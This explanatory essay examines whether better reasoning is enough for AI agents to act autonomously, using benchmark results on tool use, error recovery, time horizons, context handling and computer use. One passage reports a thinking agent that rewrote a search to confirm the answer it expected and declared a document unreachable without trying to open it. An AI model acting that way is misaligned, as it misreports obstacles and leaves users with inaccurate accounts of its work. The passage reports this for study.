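The Qwen3 models rarely went wrong when they had no tools, so later training has reduced that problem, although the comparison can't isolate which part was responsible. The models still often misused irrelevant tools. Yin and colleagues cut the error rate by training a model to prefer better responses over worse ones, but the model then became less useful at its real tasks.

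### The same model with reasoning on and off

Testing the same model with reasoning on and off removes the differences in size and training data that complicate most comparisons. *DeepSeek-V3.2* (2025) reports such tests of a model DeepSeek released at the end of 2025. The model scored between 72% and 74% on SWE-bench Verified in several harnesses, with or without a long chain of thought. On Terminal-Bench 2.0, which tests command-line work, it scored 46.4% with reasoning and 39.3% without. However, DeepSeek's way of storing reasoning didn't work with the harness it used for the test without reasoning, so the two scores came from different harnesses and the difference can't be credited to reasoning.

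The model in the SWE-bench result had learned from a great deal of reasoning before it was tested with reasoning switched off. It had also practised agentic tasks with and without reasoning. A model may not need to write out steps that training has made routine, so the result doesn't prove that reasoning is unimportant for repairing software.

The effect of reasoning also depends on the kind of action. *How Foundational Skills Influence VLM-based Embodied Agents* (2026) tested Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Opus 4 as agents that must see, plan and control a body. Asking the models to think before each action improved their perception and planning but made them worse at alignment and navigation, which depend on precise movements. A long chain of thought probably does little to help a model judge how far to turn.

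Thinking can also stop an agent from looking something up. *Can Small Agents Collaborate to Beat a Single Large Language Model?* (2026) compares two versions of a model that directs other agents, one with thinking on and one with it off. In one case, the thinking version worked out a calculation itself and got it wrong, while the non-thinking version correctly ran code. In another, the thinking version rewrote a search to confirm the answer it already expected. It also decided that an online document was unreachable without trying to open it. These examples were chosen to show how thinking can hurt, so they don't indicate how often it does.

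Too little reasoning also causes failures. *Don't Overthink, Don't Underthink* (2026) studied one agent on mathematics problems and on GAIA, a test for general assistants. When the agent reasoned too much, it took longer and called more tools without a matching improvement in its answers. When it reasoned too little, its answers were consistently wrong or incomplete. The main kind of failure differed between the two tests, so no fixed amount of reasoning would have suited both.

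### How DeepSeek and Moonshot AI narrowed the gap

DeepSeek started with long reasoning in R1, and Moonshot AI started with agentic work in Kimi K2, but both companies later released models that reason between tool calls.

For V3.2, DeepSeek trained separate specialist models in six areas, three of them agentic, and used their output to teach one general model. DeepSeek already had examples of reasoning without tools and of tool use without reasoning. To combine the two, it instructed the model to call tools in the middle of its reasoning. The model did this correctly only some of the time, but that produced enough correct attempts for reinforcement learning to reward.

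DeepSeek then trained the model on about 85,000 agentic tasks:

| Kind of task | Number | Environment |
|---|---|---|
| Searching for information | 50,275 | Real search tools |
| Repairing software | 24,667 | Real code repositories |
| Solving problems by running code | 5,908 | Real programming notebooks |
| General tasks, such as planning a trip | 4,417 | 1,827 synthetic environments |

An automated agent built the synthetic environments, including the tools, the tasks and the programs that check the answers. One task was to plan a three-day trip from Hangzhou with no repeated restaurants and a food budget that depends on the price of the hotel. DeepSeek kept only tasks that the model had solved at least once in 100 attempts, so every task could produce some learning signal.

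It also corrected R1's handling of context, which threw away earlier reasoning when a new message arrived. An agent using R1's method would have had to think through the whole problem again after each tool call. V3.2 keeps its reasoning until the user writes again. This change removed an obstacle to using the reasoning the model already had, without giving it a new ability.

V3.2 scored close to GPT-5 on several agentic tests, including SWE-bench Verified (73.1% to GPT-5's 74.9%) and a test of customer-service tasks (80.3% to 80.2%). It was also much better than R1 at using tools, but its other training had changed too, so the improvement can't all be attributed to the agentic tasks. V3.2 still checked its own work so many times on some tool-using tasks that it ran out of context, which lowered its scores.

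Moonshot's K2 Thinking caught up with the leading models in mathematics, but its skill with tools was uneven. DeepSeek published these comparisons, in which all three models could reason while using tools:

| Test | Kimi K2 Thinking | DeepSeek-V3.2 | Claude Sonnet 4.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| AIME 2025 (mathematics) | 94.5% | 93.1% | 87.0% |
| GPQA Diamond (science) | 84.5% | 82.4% | 83.4% |
| SWE-bench Verified | 71.3% | 73.1% | 77.2% |
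| Terminal-Bench 2.0 | 35.7% | 46.4% | 42.8% |
| MCP-Mark (tool use) | 20.4% | 38.0% | 33.3% |
| Tool-Decathlon (tool use) | 17.6% | 35.2% | 38.6% |

K2 Thinking and V3.2 score about the same in mathematics and science, but V3.2 scores almost twice as high on the two tests of tool use. Claude Sonnet 4.5 scores lowest of the three in mathematics but highest in repairing software. DeepSeek ran one of the tool-use tests, MCP-Mark, in its own environment, which may have favored V3.2, but that wouldn't explain why Claude also beat K2 Thinking on it.

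These results make it hard to argue that reasoning scores determine how well a model acts. They also suggest that autonomy isn't one separate skill, because K2 Thinking is only 2 points behind V3.2 at repairing software but far behind it at using unfamiliar tools. Both companies trained their models to act, so the gap in tool use must come from differences in that training or in the models themselves, but we can't tell which from scores published by a competitor.

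## Long tasks and recovery from errors

An agent can fail at a long task even if every step is easy for it, because each step is another chance to go wrong. Suppose it gets each step right with probability *p*, and a single error ruins the task. Its chance of getting *t* steps right in a row is then pᵗ. Setting this equal to a success rate *s* and solving for *t* gives the longest task that the agent completes at that rate:

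t = ln(s) / ln(p)

An agent that gets 99% of its steps right has a 50% chance of completing about 69 steps without an error. One that gets 99.9% right has the same chance of completing about 693. The second agent can do tasks ten times as long, but would score less than one percentage point higher on a test of single steps. Sinha, Arun and colleagues use this relationship between accuracy and task length in *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns* (2025) to argue that short tests can make progress look as if it is slowing while the length of task that models can complete is still growing exponentially.

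The arithmetic of compounding errors supports the view that autonomy follows from reasoning. If better reasoning makes a model slightly less likely to err at each step, it can complete much longer tasks without practicing them.

### Repairing nine errors in ten

Errors are often repairable, though. Suppose the agent still gets only 99% of its steps right but notices and repairs nine errors in ten. Only one step in a thousand now ruins the task, so the agent can again complete about 693 steps at a 50% success rate. If it repairs a fraction *r* of its errors, the formula becomes approximately

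t ≈ ln(1/s) / ((1 − p)(1 − r))

Making a tenth as many errors has the same effect as leaving a tenth as many unrepaired. Repairs often add little time. The agent makes about seven errors in 693 steps, so if each takes ten extra steps to fix, the job becomes about 10% longer.

So better recovery can extend the length of tasks a model can complete as much as better accuracy does. The formula doesn't show whether recovery is a separate skill. A model might notice a bad edit because it reasons well about the test results, or because it often had to fix its own mistakes in training. The formula also assumes that errors are equally likely at every step, which is wrong for many models.

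### A hundred turns of addition

Sinha and colleagues designed a task that requires no planning and no outside knowledge. They gave the model a dictionary that paired common five-letter words with whole numbers from −99 to 99. On each turn it received one word and had to add that word's number to a running total. In the main experiment the models answered without a chain of thought. All but the two smallest got the first turn right nearly every time. But the best of them, Qwen3-32B, had less than a 50% chance of getting through 15 turns without a mistake. With a constant accuracy of 99% per turn, it would have had about a 50% chance of getting through 69.

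Accuracy on individual turns also fell as the task went on. Longer text may be harder for models to use, or their earlier mistakes may make later ones more likely. To separate these explanations, Sinha and colleagues rewrote the conversation so that a chosen share of the model's earlier answers was wrong, then measured its accuracy on turn 100. The largest models were still nearly perfect when the history contained no errors, but their accuracy fell as the share of errors rose. The researchers call this effect *self-conditioning*. They suspect that it comes from training models to predict likely text, since a conversation full of wrong answers is likely to continue with another one.

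They looked at several possible remedies:

| Change | Effect |
|---|---|
| A larger model | Lasts for more turns and copes better with a long history, but past errors still cause new ones |
| Thinking before each answer | Accuracy on turn 100 stays steady even if every earlier answer was wrong |
| A prompt to check the earlier total first | Helps some models in the early turns, then uses up the context and makes them collapse sooner; barely helps thinking models |
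| Keeping only the most recent turns in context | Lets the model continue for much longer |

The result for thinking models favours the view that general reasoning is enough. Developers had trained these models to reason by reinforcement learning, and the effect went away even though the models had no further practice at recovering from errors. Reasoning also helped when the researchers asked models to add up the values of many words in one turn. DeepSeek-V3 failed at four words when it answered directly, while its reasoning counterpart R1 managed more than 100. GPT-5 reached 2,176 words with at least 80% accuracy, compared with 432 for Claude Sonnet 4 and 120 for Gemini 2.5 Pro.

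However, the thinking models' chains of thought did not refer back to their earlier answers, so the models seem to have ignored their errors rather than repaired them. The agent in the online shop can't deal with a bad edit by ignoring it. Sinha and colleagues accept that doing well on their task is necessary but not sufficient for long real tasks, and their measure gives no credit for correcting a mistake.

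The failure of the checking prompt also counts against the view that models that can reason can therefore recover from errors. The thinking models often failed at the check itself, sometimes by making new arithmetic errors while recalculating. *The Ineliminable Anchor* (2026) makes the related point that asking a model to reconsider can spoil a correct answer. When errors are rare, an agent that repairs nine in ten but also breaks one correct step in a hundred may gain almost nothing.

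To see whether self-conditioning matters outside their own task, Sinha and colleagues read through failures that other researchers had annotated. About 20% of the failures on GAIA, 33% on the online shopping test WebShop and 48% on ALFWorld looked like self-conditioning. In one, the agent kept rewording a search and paging through irrelevant results. These percentages are rough, since an agent may repeat a failed search just because it has no better idea.

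### How METR's agents failed

If recovery is a skill of its own, it might improve at a different time from reasoning. METR has a little evidence on this. For *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks*, its researchers read a random sample of failed attempts by a November 2023 version of GPT-4 and by o1, and gave each failure one main cause:

| Cause of failure | GPT-4 | o1 |
|---|---|---|
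| Poor planning or choice of tool | 4 | 6 |
| Wrong reasoning or mental arithmetic | 6 | 7 |
| Giving up or submitting too early | 8 | 16 |
| Repeating an action that had failed | 12 | 2 |
| Other | 1 | 1 |
| Total | 31 | 32 |

The fall in repeated actions from 12 to 2 is unlikely to be due to chance. Reasoning errors made up about the same share of both models' failures. But o1 solved more of the tasks, so its failures came from harder ones, and these figures don't show that only recovery improved.

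METR saw agents become better at recovering from mistakes starting with GPT-4o, which is not a reasoning model. On one debugging task, GPT-4 Turbo never got past a misplaced backslash it had introduced. Claude 3.5 Sonnet, also without long reasoning, put its code in the wrong place, failed several times to move it, and then rewrote the whole file. So at least some improvement in recovery came before developers began training models to reason at length. That improvement may have come from better general ability, since these models were also better programmers than GPT-4.

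o1 itself complicates the comparison. It struggled so much to use tools and respond to feedback that METR ran it in a different harness. At each turn, that harness had o1 propose six possible commands and score all of them twice, then ran the one with the highest average. A repeat of a failed command would often have scored badly, so the harness may deserve some of the credit for the fall from 12 to 2. That a strong reasoner needed this help at all is a point for people who think acting needs its own training.

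Half of o1's failures came from stopping too early, often without checking the answer. In the bug-fixing example, this would be a failure at the last step, deciding whether the job is finished, which a reasoning test barely measures. METR also noticed that agents did badly when they got no feedback on whether they were right, such as when they had to work out a hidden function from only a few tests.

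METR's paper attributes longer time horizons to improvements in reliability, error recovery, reasoning and tool use, but does not measure how much each contributed. *Beyond the Leaderboard* (2026), a review of agent failures, nevertheless cites METR as crediting mainly reliability and error recovery. METR also suggests that faster growth since 2024 could have come from reinforcement learning aimed at making models more agentic, and warns that this might be a one-off gain.

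### Counting repaired errors

Snorkel AI's *Coding agents don't need to be perfect, they need to recover* (2026) counted about 4,000 errors in eight models' 1,805 attempts at coding tasks. Successful attempts averaged 2.09 errors and failed ones 2.71, a fairly small difference. But agents recovered from 95.0% of the errors in successful attempts and only 73.5% in failed ones. Snorkel concludes that recovery separates successful attempts from failed ones.

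This is close to being true by definition, since an error that the agent never repairs is often the reason the attempt fails. Snorkel also sells training data and environments, so it has an interest in presenting recovery as something to train. Its figures for individual models are more useful, because multiplying the number of errors by the share left unrepaired gives the quantity that matters in the formula:

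| Model | Errors per task | Share repaired | Unrepaired errors per task |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 2.09 | 87.0% | 0.27 |
| Qwen 3 Coder | 3.04 | 83.5% | 0.50 |
| Nemotron 3 Nano | 2.97 | 70.2% | 0.89 |

Qwen 3 Coder and Nemotron 3 Nano make about the same number of errors, so Qwen's advantage over Nemotron comes almost entirely from recovery. Claude Opus 4.5 makes the fewest errors and repairs the largest share of them, and its lead over Qwen comes more from making fewer errors than from better recovery. One would expect the same model to be best at both if avoiding errors and recovering from them depend on general ability, but three models are far too few to establish that.

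Recovery also depended heavily on the kind of error. Agents recovered from 96% of errors in which they lacked permission to run a file, which a standard command fixes, but from only 16% of failures to find a server by name, which an agent usually can't fix. Many of the repairs Snorkel describes consist of reading a clear error message and applying a known remedy. A good programmer who had never run an agent could do that from knowledge alone. An agent that edits the wrong file may get no error message, and Snorkel's figures provide little evidence of how often agents notice such errors.

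### Starting from a failed attempt

Letta's *Introducing Recovery-Bench* (2025) tests recovery more directly. Letta, which builds memory systems for agents, had a weak model, GPT-4o-mini, attempt command-line tasks from Terminal-Bench and kept the failed attempts. Letta then started stronger agents from the state each failed attempt had left, including the altered files and the record of GPT-4o-mini's actions.

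Five models averaged 26.3% on the original tasks but only 11.2% from these damaged starting points. Some of the drop may come from task selection, because the tasks that GPT-4o-mini failed are probably harder than average. If GPT-4o-mini had solved 10% of the original tasks, and the stronger models had solved all of those too, the stronger models would have averaged about 18% on the remaining tasks even from a clean start. Selection would then explain roughly half of the drop.

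Letta also varied how much the new agent knew about the failed attempt. Agents that inherited only the altered files did worse than on the original tasks, those also given a summary of the earlier actions did worse still, and those given the full record did worst. Selection can't explain this ordering if the tasks were the same in all three conditions. An agent that could learn from the earlier mistakes should do better with a record of them, so these agents were apparently imitating the failed attempt. The effect looks like self-conditioning, except that the mistakes were another model's.

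The models also ranked differently at recovery. GPT-5 came first despite scoring only 20.2% on the original tasks, while Claude Sonnet 4, which led those tasks with 34.8%, came third. o4-mini had the lowest original score but recovered much better than GPT-4.1. Letta concludes that recovery is a distinct capability, unrelated to ability at fresh tasks.

Five models are too few to show that two abilities are unrelated. Reasoning might also explain the changes in rank. GPT-5 and o4-mini are reasoning models and GPT-4.1 is not, and GPT-5 was by far the best at Sinha and colleagues' long additions. Reasoning may have protected GPT-5 and o4-mini from the bad example in their context, just as it protected the thinking models from their own wrong answers. If so, the test shows that recovery differs from skill at fresh command-line tasks, but not that it differs from reasoning. One could check this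 by running each model on Recovery-Bench with its reasoning on and off.

### Why Claude Opus 4.5's time horizons are so far apart

The arithmetic at the start of this section also predicts the ratio between METR's 80% and 50% time horizons. If a task that takes a person twice as long has twice as many steps, the 80% horizon should be ln(0.8)/ln(0.5), or about 0.32, times the 50% horizon. This ratio doesn't depend on the agent's error rate or on the share of errors it repairs, provided that share stays the same throughout the task.

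Toby Ord's *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?* (2025) proposed that a constant rate of failure explains METR's data. This fits Claude 3.7 Sonnet, whose 80% and 50% horizons on METR's original tasks were about 20 and 55 minutes, a ratio of 0.36. It fits Claude Opus 4.5 badly. According to METR's announcement, reposted in *Claude Opus 4.5 achieves 50%-time horizon of around 4 hrs 49 mins*, that model's 80% horizon was only 27 minutes, about 0.09 of its 50% horizon. With a constant failure rate, its 80% horizon would have been 93 minutes.

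Chance could be part of the reason, because METR had few long tasks. *How to game the METR plot* gives the 95% confidence interval for the 50% horizon as 1 hour 49 minutes to 20 hours 25 minutes. At the bottom of that range, the ratio of the 80% horizon to the 50% horizon would be 0.25, not far from the prediction. But METR's original paper found that models' 80% horizons were generally 4 to 6 times shorter than their 50% horizons, a ratio of 0.17 to 0.25. So the constant-error model seems somewhat wrong for AI models in general.

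Agents might also become less likely to fail as a task goes on. An agent that has worked for an hour without failing has probably understood the job and set up its tools properly. In February 2026 Ord adopted this explanation and gave up the assumption of a constant failure rate.

But the same gap can appear even if no agent's error rate changes, because some tasks are much harder for AI than others that take a person just as long. Suppose an agent has a constant error rate on each of two kinds of task. On the first kind, which makes up 40% of tasks, its chance of success is 50% when the task takes a person 30 minutes, and halves with every further 30 minutes. On the second kind, the chance is 50% at 18 hours and halves with every further 18 hours. Averaged over both kinds, the agent would succeed 80% of the time on tasks of about 28 minutes and 50% of the time on tasks of about 4 hours 46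 minutes, which are almost exactly Claude Opus 4.5's figures.

Zhao (2026), in *Within-task hazards of AI agents*, proves a general version of this. If a model's success follows METR's type of curve and its 80% horizon is at most a quarter of its 50% horizon, a mixture of tasks could have produced the curve even if the error rate within each task stayed constant or rose. So the gap between Claude Opus 4.5's horizons is no evidence that the model becomes more reliable during a task.

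Running the same task several times helps distinguish these explanations. Suppose an agent succeeds half the time on tasks of a certain length. If those tasks are equally hard for it, two attempts at the same task will both succeed a quarter of the time. If it always solves half the tasks and never solves the rest, both attempts will succeed half the time. METR's agents are closer to the second pattern than they would be if tasks of equal length were equally hard. Zhao, Nguyen and Fithian found that 83% of the sets of repeated attempts were all successes or all failures, compared with about 60% expected if the attempts were independent.

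Zhao used the repeated attempts to estimate whether error rates rise or fall during a task. No model showed clear evidence of a fall. For five leading models on METR's original tasks, including Claude Opus 4.5, the estimates pointed to a rise, which would fit self-conditioning. The evidence of a rise is fragile because it assumes that a long task is like a short one continued for longer, and METR never tests the same task at several lengths. The estimates could also mean that the difficulty of tasks for AI grows faster than the time people need to complete them. On METR's newer set of tasks, the evidence of a rise disappeared when Zhao used only the tasks on which METR had timed people.

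If differences between tasks explain most of the gap, many of Claude Opus 4.5's failures happen because the model lacks something the task requires. It would fail those tasks again on another attempt, and better recovery from random slips wouldn't prevent these failures. People who see autonomy as a bundle of skills would expect this, because an agent could lack one skill and have the rest. But the missing ability could also be reasoning through a particularly hard step, and horizons don't show which is missing.

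### What the agent keeps in its context

An agent can make a mistake because it has forgotten something it worked out earlier. How much it remembers depends on the harness, and for GPT-6 Astra, which OpenAI released in September 2026, this made an enormous difference. ARC-AGI-3 is a set of unfamiliar turn-based games that come without instructions, so a player has to explore, work out the rules and the goal, and then plan. The score compares the number of actions an agent needs with the number people need. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reports results in two harnesses:

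| Reasoning effort | Standard harness | Harness with OpenAI's context features |
|---|---|---|
| Maximum | 62.7% | 98.6% |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% |
| Medium | 38.6% | 98.4% |
| Low | 17.5% | 98.0% |
| None | 35.2% | 96.7% |

ARC Prize, which runs the test, uses the standard harness to compare models from different companies under the same conditions. The standard harness lets the model carry forward only the notes it writes. The other harness also keeps the model's private reasoning from one request to the next and uses *compaction*, which replaces the older part of a long conversation with a summary.

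Astra scored 34 points higher with the context features and its reasoning effort set to none than it did in the standard harness at maximum effort. On the games it solved in both setups, it used 49% fewer tokens with the context features. Astra was competent at taking notes in the standard harness, where it invented a compact shorthand for the positions of objects, the rules and its unfinished plans, but the notes were a poor substitute for its reasoning.

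OpenAI had seen the same problem in July with an earlier model, GPT-5.6 Sol. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) explains that the official harness discarded Sol's reasoning after every action, so Sol had to work out the game again on each turn. The harness also dropped the oldest messages once the conversation passed 175,000 characters. Keeping the reasoning and turning on compaction raised Sol's score on the public games from 13.3% to 38.3%, while Sol produced only a sixth as much output as before.

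The software around a model, or harness, does not seem to be enough for autonomy. With similar features, Sol failed to reach 40%, while Astra nearly completed the test. The two were scored on different sets of games, so the comparison is loose, but the large difference suggests that a harness can only reveal an ability the model already has. Strands Agents' *Our production SDK hit 99.95% on ARC-AGI-3* reports a similar result for Claude Opus 5, which ARC Prize had scored at 30.16%. That report comes from a vendor testing its own harness, and it does not isolate the effect of memory.

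At first glance, the gap supports the reasoning view. Astra could already reason well enough to finish the games and needed only access to its earlier reasoning. It received no new training between the two tests. DeepSeek made a similar change to V3.2, so that the model's reasoning was no longer discarded after each tool call.

However, OpenAI also says that it trains its models with their reasoning retained and with summaries in place of long histories. These conditions are close to those of the second harness, so part of the gap may arise because the standard harness removes something the models learned to rely on. A model trained with only its own notes might write better ones and lose less in the standard harness. Without testing such a model, one can't tell how much of Astra's 99.9% depends on practice at working with a managed context.

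Amodei told Patel that models may degrade beyond the context length they were trained at, which is another reason to think training matters here. He regards this as an engineering problem, though he allows that training at longer lengths may be harder. Compaction can avoid the problem by keeping each stretch of work within the trained length, but the agent then depends on the summary of its earlier work. If the online shop's agent has learned that two files apply the discount, and the summary mentions only one, good reasoning in the next stretch won't recover the missing fact unless the agent happens to search for it again.

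Practice could plausibly improve an agent's summaries. In reinforcement learning on long tasks, an agent whose summary left out the second file would fail the final test more often, so training would favour summaries that mention it. A model that practises only on single questions never has to decide what it will need to know later in a task. But deciding what matters is also a large part of reasoning about a problem, so a better reasoner might write better summaries without such practice.

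The experiments give conflicting results on how much an agent should remember. Sinha and colleagues' models did better when they saw fewer of their earlier turns, and Letta's agents did worse with a full record of what had gone wrong, while Sol and Astra did much better when they kept their reasoning. Differences between the tasks probably explain much of this. A model keeping a running total needs only the last correct number, so older turns can do little except mislead it. But a model playing an unfamiliar game has to rediscover the rules if it forgets them. The history of a long software job contains both kinds of material, so the agent has to keep what it learned about a file while dropping the failed edits that led to it.

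## Operating a computer as a test case

Computer use is a good test of whether better reasoning is enough for autonomy, because for several years models were much worse at it than at reasoning, and anyone who thinks reasoning is enough has to explain that gap. When the best models could already solve competition mathematics problems and repair real software, they still failed more than half of a set of desktop tasks that take a person about two minutes each.

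### What the screen adds

An agent that operates a computer usually receives a screenshot, chooses an action such as a click at certain coordinates, and then receives a new screenshot. Suppose the owner of the online shop asks it to refund a customer through the payment company's website. The agent has to read the order number from an image, locate the refund button to within a few pixels, notice that a confirmation box has opened, and wait for the page to load before clicking again. It can work out that it should click the refund button next, but it can't locate the button by reasoning alone.

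Early agents often failed at this. OSWorld, which XLANG Lab at the University of Hong Kong released in April 2024, gives agents everyday tasks on a virtual computer. According to METR's *How Does Time Horizon Vary Across Domains?* (2025), OSWorld's creators examined 550 failures and found inaccurate clicks in more than 75%. The agents had written detailed, accurate plans but then clicked in the wrong place. *How Benchmarks Mis-Score Computer-Use Agents* (2026) reports that AppAgent, which operates smartphones, could also identify the right button and then tap in the wrong place.

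Models have since become much better at finding buttons. In ScreenSpot-Pro, a model must point to the right place in high-resolution screenshots of professional software. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* reports a score of 92.7% for Astra, compared with 76.9% for GPT-5.6 Sol.

Timing errors are harder to fix. *OSWorld 2.0* (Yuan et al., 2026) describes a hotel-booking page with a pop-up that keeps moving. The agent sees the close button and correctly decides to click it, but the pop-up has moved by the time the click arrives. Thinking for longer would make this worse, because the screen would have more time to change.

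### Training on recorded clicks and copied websites

Developers can start with demonstrations. A person does a task while software records each screen and the action that followed, and the model learns to predict the action from the screen. The Mind2Web collection, for instance, has action sequences for 2,350 tasks on 137 websites, according to HackerNoon's *Can Your AI Actually Use a Computer?*. Demonstrations can teach a model what buttons look like and what they do. But a person who does the task well rarely opens the wrong menu, so the demonstrations include few examples of how to get out of one.

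Reinforcement learning can teach this, because the agent gets into the wrong menus by itself and earns a reward only if it finishes the task. The agent needs somewhere to practise, and many developers use copies of real sites. REAL has 112 tasks on replicas of sites such as Amazon and DoorDash. One reward function checks whether the agent found the right information, and another checks whether it took the right actions. REAL is a benchmark, but the same design works for training.

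Amazon gave its agent reasoning problems before it practised on websites, including competition mathematics, short programs, and questions about charts and tables. Amazon penalised the model for drifting too far from its earlier behaviour, which helped to prevent invalid actions. Amazon says the resulting model consistently beat one trained only on examples.

Anthropic offered computer use in a general model, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, in October 2024, while OpenAI and Google began with separate models for it. OpenAI released its Computer-Using Agent in January 2025. According to gentic.news, it scored 87% on WebVoyager, which uses popular live websites, and 58.1% on WebArena, which uses imitation websites. Google had a version of Gemini 2.5 for computer use, then built the ability into Gemini 3.5 Flash, according to The Decoder's *Google bakes computer control directly into Gemini 3.5 Flash*. OpenAI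 says Astra combines its advances in computer use with "targeted training for professional environments", so the company has not relied on general reasoning alone.

### OSWorld scores since 2024

| Date | Model | OSWorld score |
|---|---|---|
| Late 2024 | Claude 3.5 Sonnet, screenshots only | 14.9% |
| September 2025 | Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 62.9% |
| December 2025 | GPT-5.2 | 47.3% |
| March 2026 | GPT-5.4 | 75.0% |
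| June 2026 | Claude Opus 4.8 | 83.4% |
| September 2026 | Claude Opus 5 | 83.4% |

The earliest score, listed in LLM Stats' *OSWorld Screenshot-only*, is Claude 3.5 Sonnet's 22.0% on an extended version of the test. Digitalic's *GPT-5.4 supera l'uomo nei task desktop* reports that GPT-5.4 scored slightly higher than the human testers, who scored about 72%. Those testers were college students, and some were probably learning the programs as they went.

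The test also changed. XLANG Lab spent more than 400 hours checking the tasks before release and still received about 300 reports of problems. In July 2025 it revised most of the instructions and graders. Epoch AI found that another 10% of the instructions had changed since then, and that about 10% of the tasks still had serious errors. Some of the rise in scores may therefore come from repairs to the test, and a model scoring in the low 80s may have little room left to improve.

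OSWorld also gives no credit for completing most of a task. *OSWorld-Pro* (Dong, 2026) breaks more than 300 tasks into over 2,800 subgoals, and Claude Opus 5 scored 75.7% on it. The mistakes Dong identifies in various models include misplaced clicks and actions unrelated to the current subgoal. Clicking is therefore still a source of failure, though Dong doesn't state in the summary how common such failures are in the best models.

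### Longer jobs in OSWorld 2.0

Most of the original OSWorld tasks take fewer than ten steps. OSWorld 2.0 has 108 much longer tasks, which take a skilled person a median of about 1.6 hours. In one, the agent has to file an expense claim using the company's rules, receipts from an email account, charges from a bank, and the employee's details from an old report. A new email changes the task partway through, and the agent should ask the user about a discrepancy before submitting.

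Yuan and colleagues built 31 websites for these tasks, including email, banking and team chat. They grade the final state of the computer against about 27 checkpoints per task. The best agent in their June 2026 paper, Claude Opus 4.8, fully completed only 20.6% of the tasks, at about $72 per task. It scored 54.8% with partial credit.

OpenAI's launch announcement reports that Astra scored 72.6% on OSWorld 2.0, but this score includes partial credit, so it is a poor guide to how many tasks Astra finished. If each task had 27 checkpoints and an agent had an independent 95% chance of passing each one, it would average 95% in partial credit but complete only 25% of the tasks (0.95²⁷). Real agents' successes cluster on certain tasks, which makes the gap smaller but still large. Astra's score also comes from a later release of the benchmark and covers only the tasks that work without internet access.

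Astra's partial score is best compared with others on the same subset, where OpenAI lists 70.2% for Claude Opus 5 and 65.7% for GPT-5.6 Sol. OpenAI does not report how many tasks Astra completed in full. On Snorkel AI's *OSWorld 2.0* leaderboard, runs with partial scores between 68% and 74% completed 31% to 39% of the tasks, so Astra's completion rate is probably near that range.

The same leaderboard, as of late November 2026, shows how quickly full completion has risen:

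| Model | Tasks completed in full | Partial score |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 44.3% | 77.7% |
| Muse Spark 1.3 | 39.3% | 69.6% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 27.3% | 62.7% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 20.6% | 54.8% |

These numbers are rough. The leaderboard has a second entry for Claude Opus 5 at the same effort setting, with only 31.4% of tasks completed and no explanation for the difference. With 108 tasks, a score near 40% has a standard error of almost 5 points. Steel, which collects results from several sources, also lists 41.7% for Claude Fable 5.1, but Anthropic modified the tasks and the grading for that run.

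### How far computer use is behind software

METR compared time horizons across domains in July 2025. It took published benchmark scores, estimated how long people need for the tasks, and calculated the horizon that would produce each score. Horizons for science questions, mathematics contests and programming ranged from 50 to 200 minutes or more, and doubled every two to six months. Horizons for computer use were 40 to 100 times shorter but grew at a similar rate.

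METR put the delay at about two years. This agrees with the other figures, because a 50-fold gap is between five and six doublings, which take almost two years at four months each. But METR considered its OSWorld estimate very uncertain, because it had only overall scores and had to assume that success falls with task length as steeply as it does for software.

The same assumption gives a crude estimate for 2026. On METR's curve, the odds of failure rise by a factor of about 1.8 each time a task doubles in length. If every OSWorld 2.0 task took the median 1.6 hours, Claude Opus 4.8's score of 20.6% would imply a horizon of about 20 minutes. The original OSWorld, where the median task takes two minutes and Opus 4.8 scored 83.4%, gives about 13 minutes. The longest software horizon METR had measured by then was at least 16 hours, roughly 50 to 75 times as long. Performance on computer-use tasks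 therefore seems to have improved about as fast as performance on software tasks, without catching up.

By November, Claude Opus 5's two results would imply a horizon of 40 to 75 minutes. METR reportedly estimates a horizon of one working week for software and research tasks, which is still 30 to 60 times longer.

Even 20 minutes may be too high an estimate for mid-2026. Claude Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.5 completed only 20% to 24% of the OSWorld 2.0 tasks that take people less than 45 minutes. How long a task takes people also predicts its difficulty for agents less well here than in software. Only 11% of the tasks that take people under half an hour were easy for the agents, partly because some involve things like closing a moving pop-up.

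### Four explanations of the lag

Patel suggests that computer use has been slow because models see too little visual data in training, because images fill the context, and because agents can't practise the same task on a live website thousands of times. Another possible explanation is that laboratories simply worked on other things first. These explanations predict different results if models become better at reasoning and nothing else changes:

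| Cause of the lag | Result of better reasoning alone |
|---|---|
| Too little visual training data | Agents make better plans but still misread screens and miss buttons |
| Screens fill the context | Agents improve at short tasks but still fail at long ones |
| Live websites can't be replayed | Agents improve little until someone builds copies to practise on |
| Laboratories gave it low priority | The lag remains until laboratories train for computer use, then closes quickly |

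**Visual data.** The misplaced clicks of 2024 fit this explanation well, but poor vision can't be the whole cause, because METR found a similar lag on WebArena, where agents could read the page's underlying text instead of looking at a picture. Poor vision also seems to matter less now. In Yuan and colleagues' tests, GPT-5.5 scored higher than Claude Opus 4.7 on tasks that need visual precision (51.2 to 43.9) but completed fewer tasks overall. The team found that agents failed mostly because they forgot constraints, missed messages that arrived partway through, guessed when they should have asked, or didn't check their work.

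Screens can't have filled the context during the original OSWorld tasks, because most took fewer than ten steps. A full context is a more plausible explanation for failures on OSWorld 2.0, where none of the agents that Yuan and colleagues plotted by task length completed any task over 163 minutes. Agents also lost details they had found hundreds of steps earlier. But long software tasks cause the same problem without any images, so these results don't show that screens are the cause.

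Patel argues that reinforcement learning is harder to apply to online shopping than to code, even though it is easy to check whether an agent has ordered the right item. Agents can practise in many copies of a code repository, but Amazon would detect and block a thousand agents trying the same checkout. The laboratory can build a copy of the shop, though Patel says this still takes a lot of labour. He expects computer use to improve quickly once AI systems can build accurate copies themselves. If he is right, better reasoning would help indirectly, by reducing the labour needed to set up the practice.

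This probably holds back training on live websites, but it doesn't explain why agents did badly on OSWorld and WebArena. OSWorld runs on virtual machines that developers can reset, and only about 10% of its tasks rely on live internet data. WebArena's websites are imitations that developers host themselves. Agents could have practised on either as often as a laboratory liked. Laboratories may have lacked a large supply of reliable tasks and graders, which XLANG Lab's 300 problem reports suggest are hard to make. Practice is also slow. Yuan and colleagues paused for three seconds after every action, so Claude Opus 4.7's average of 318 actions included about 16 minutes of waiting.

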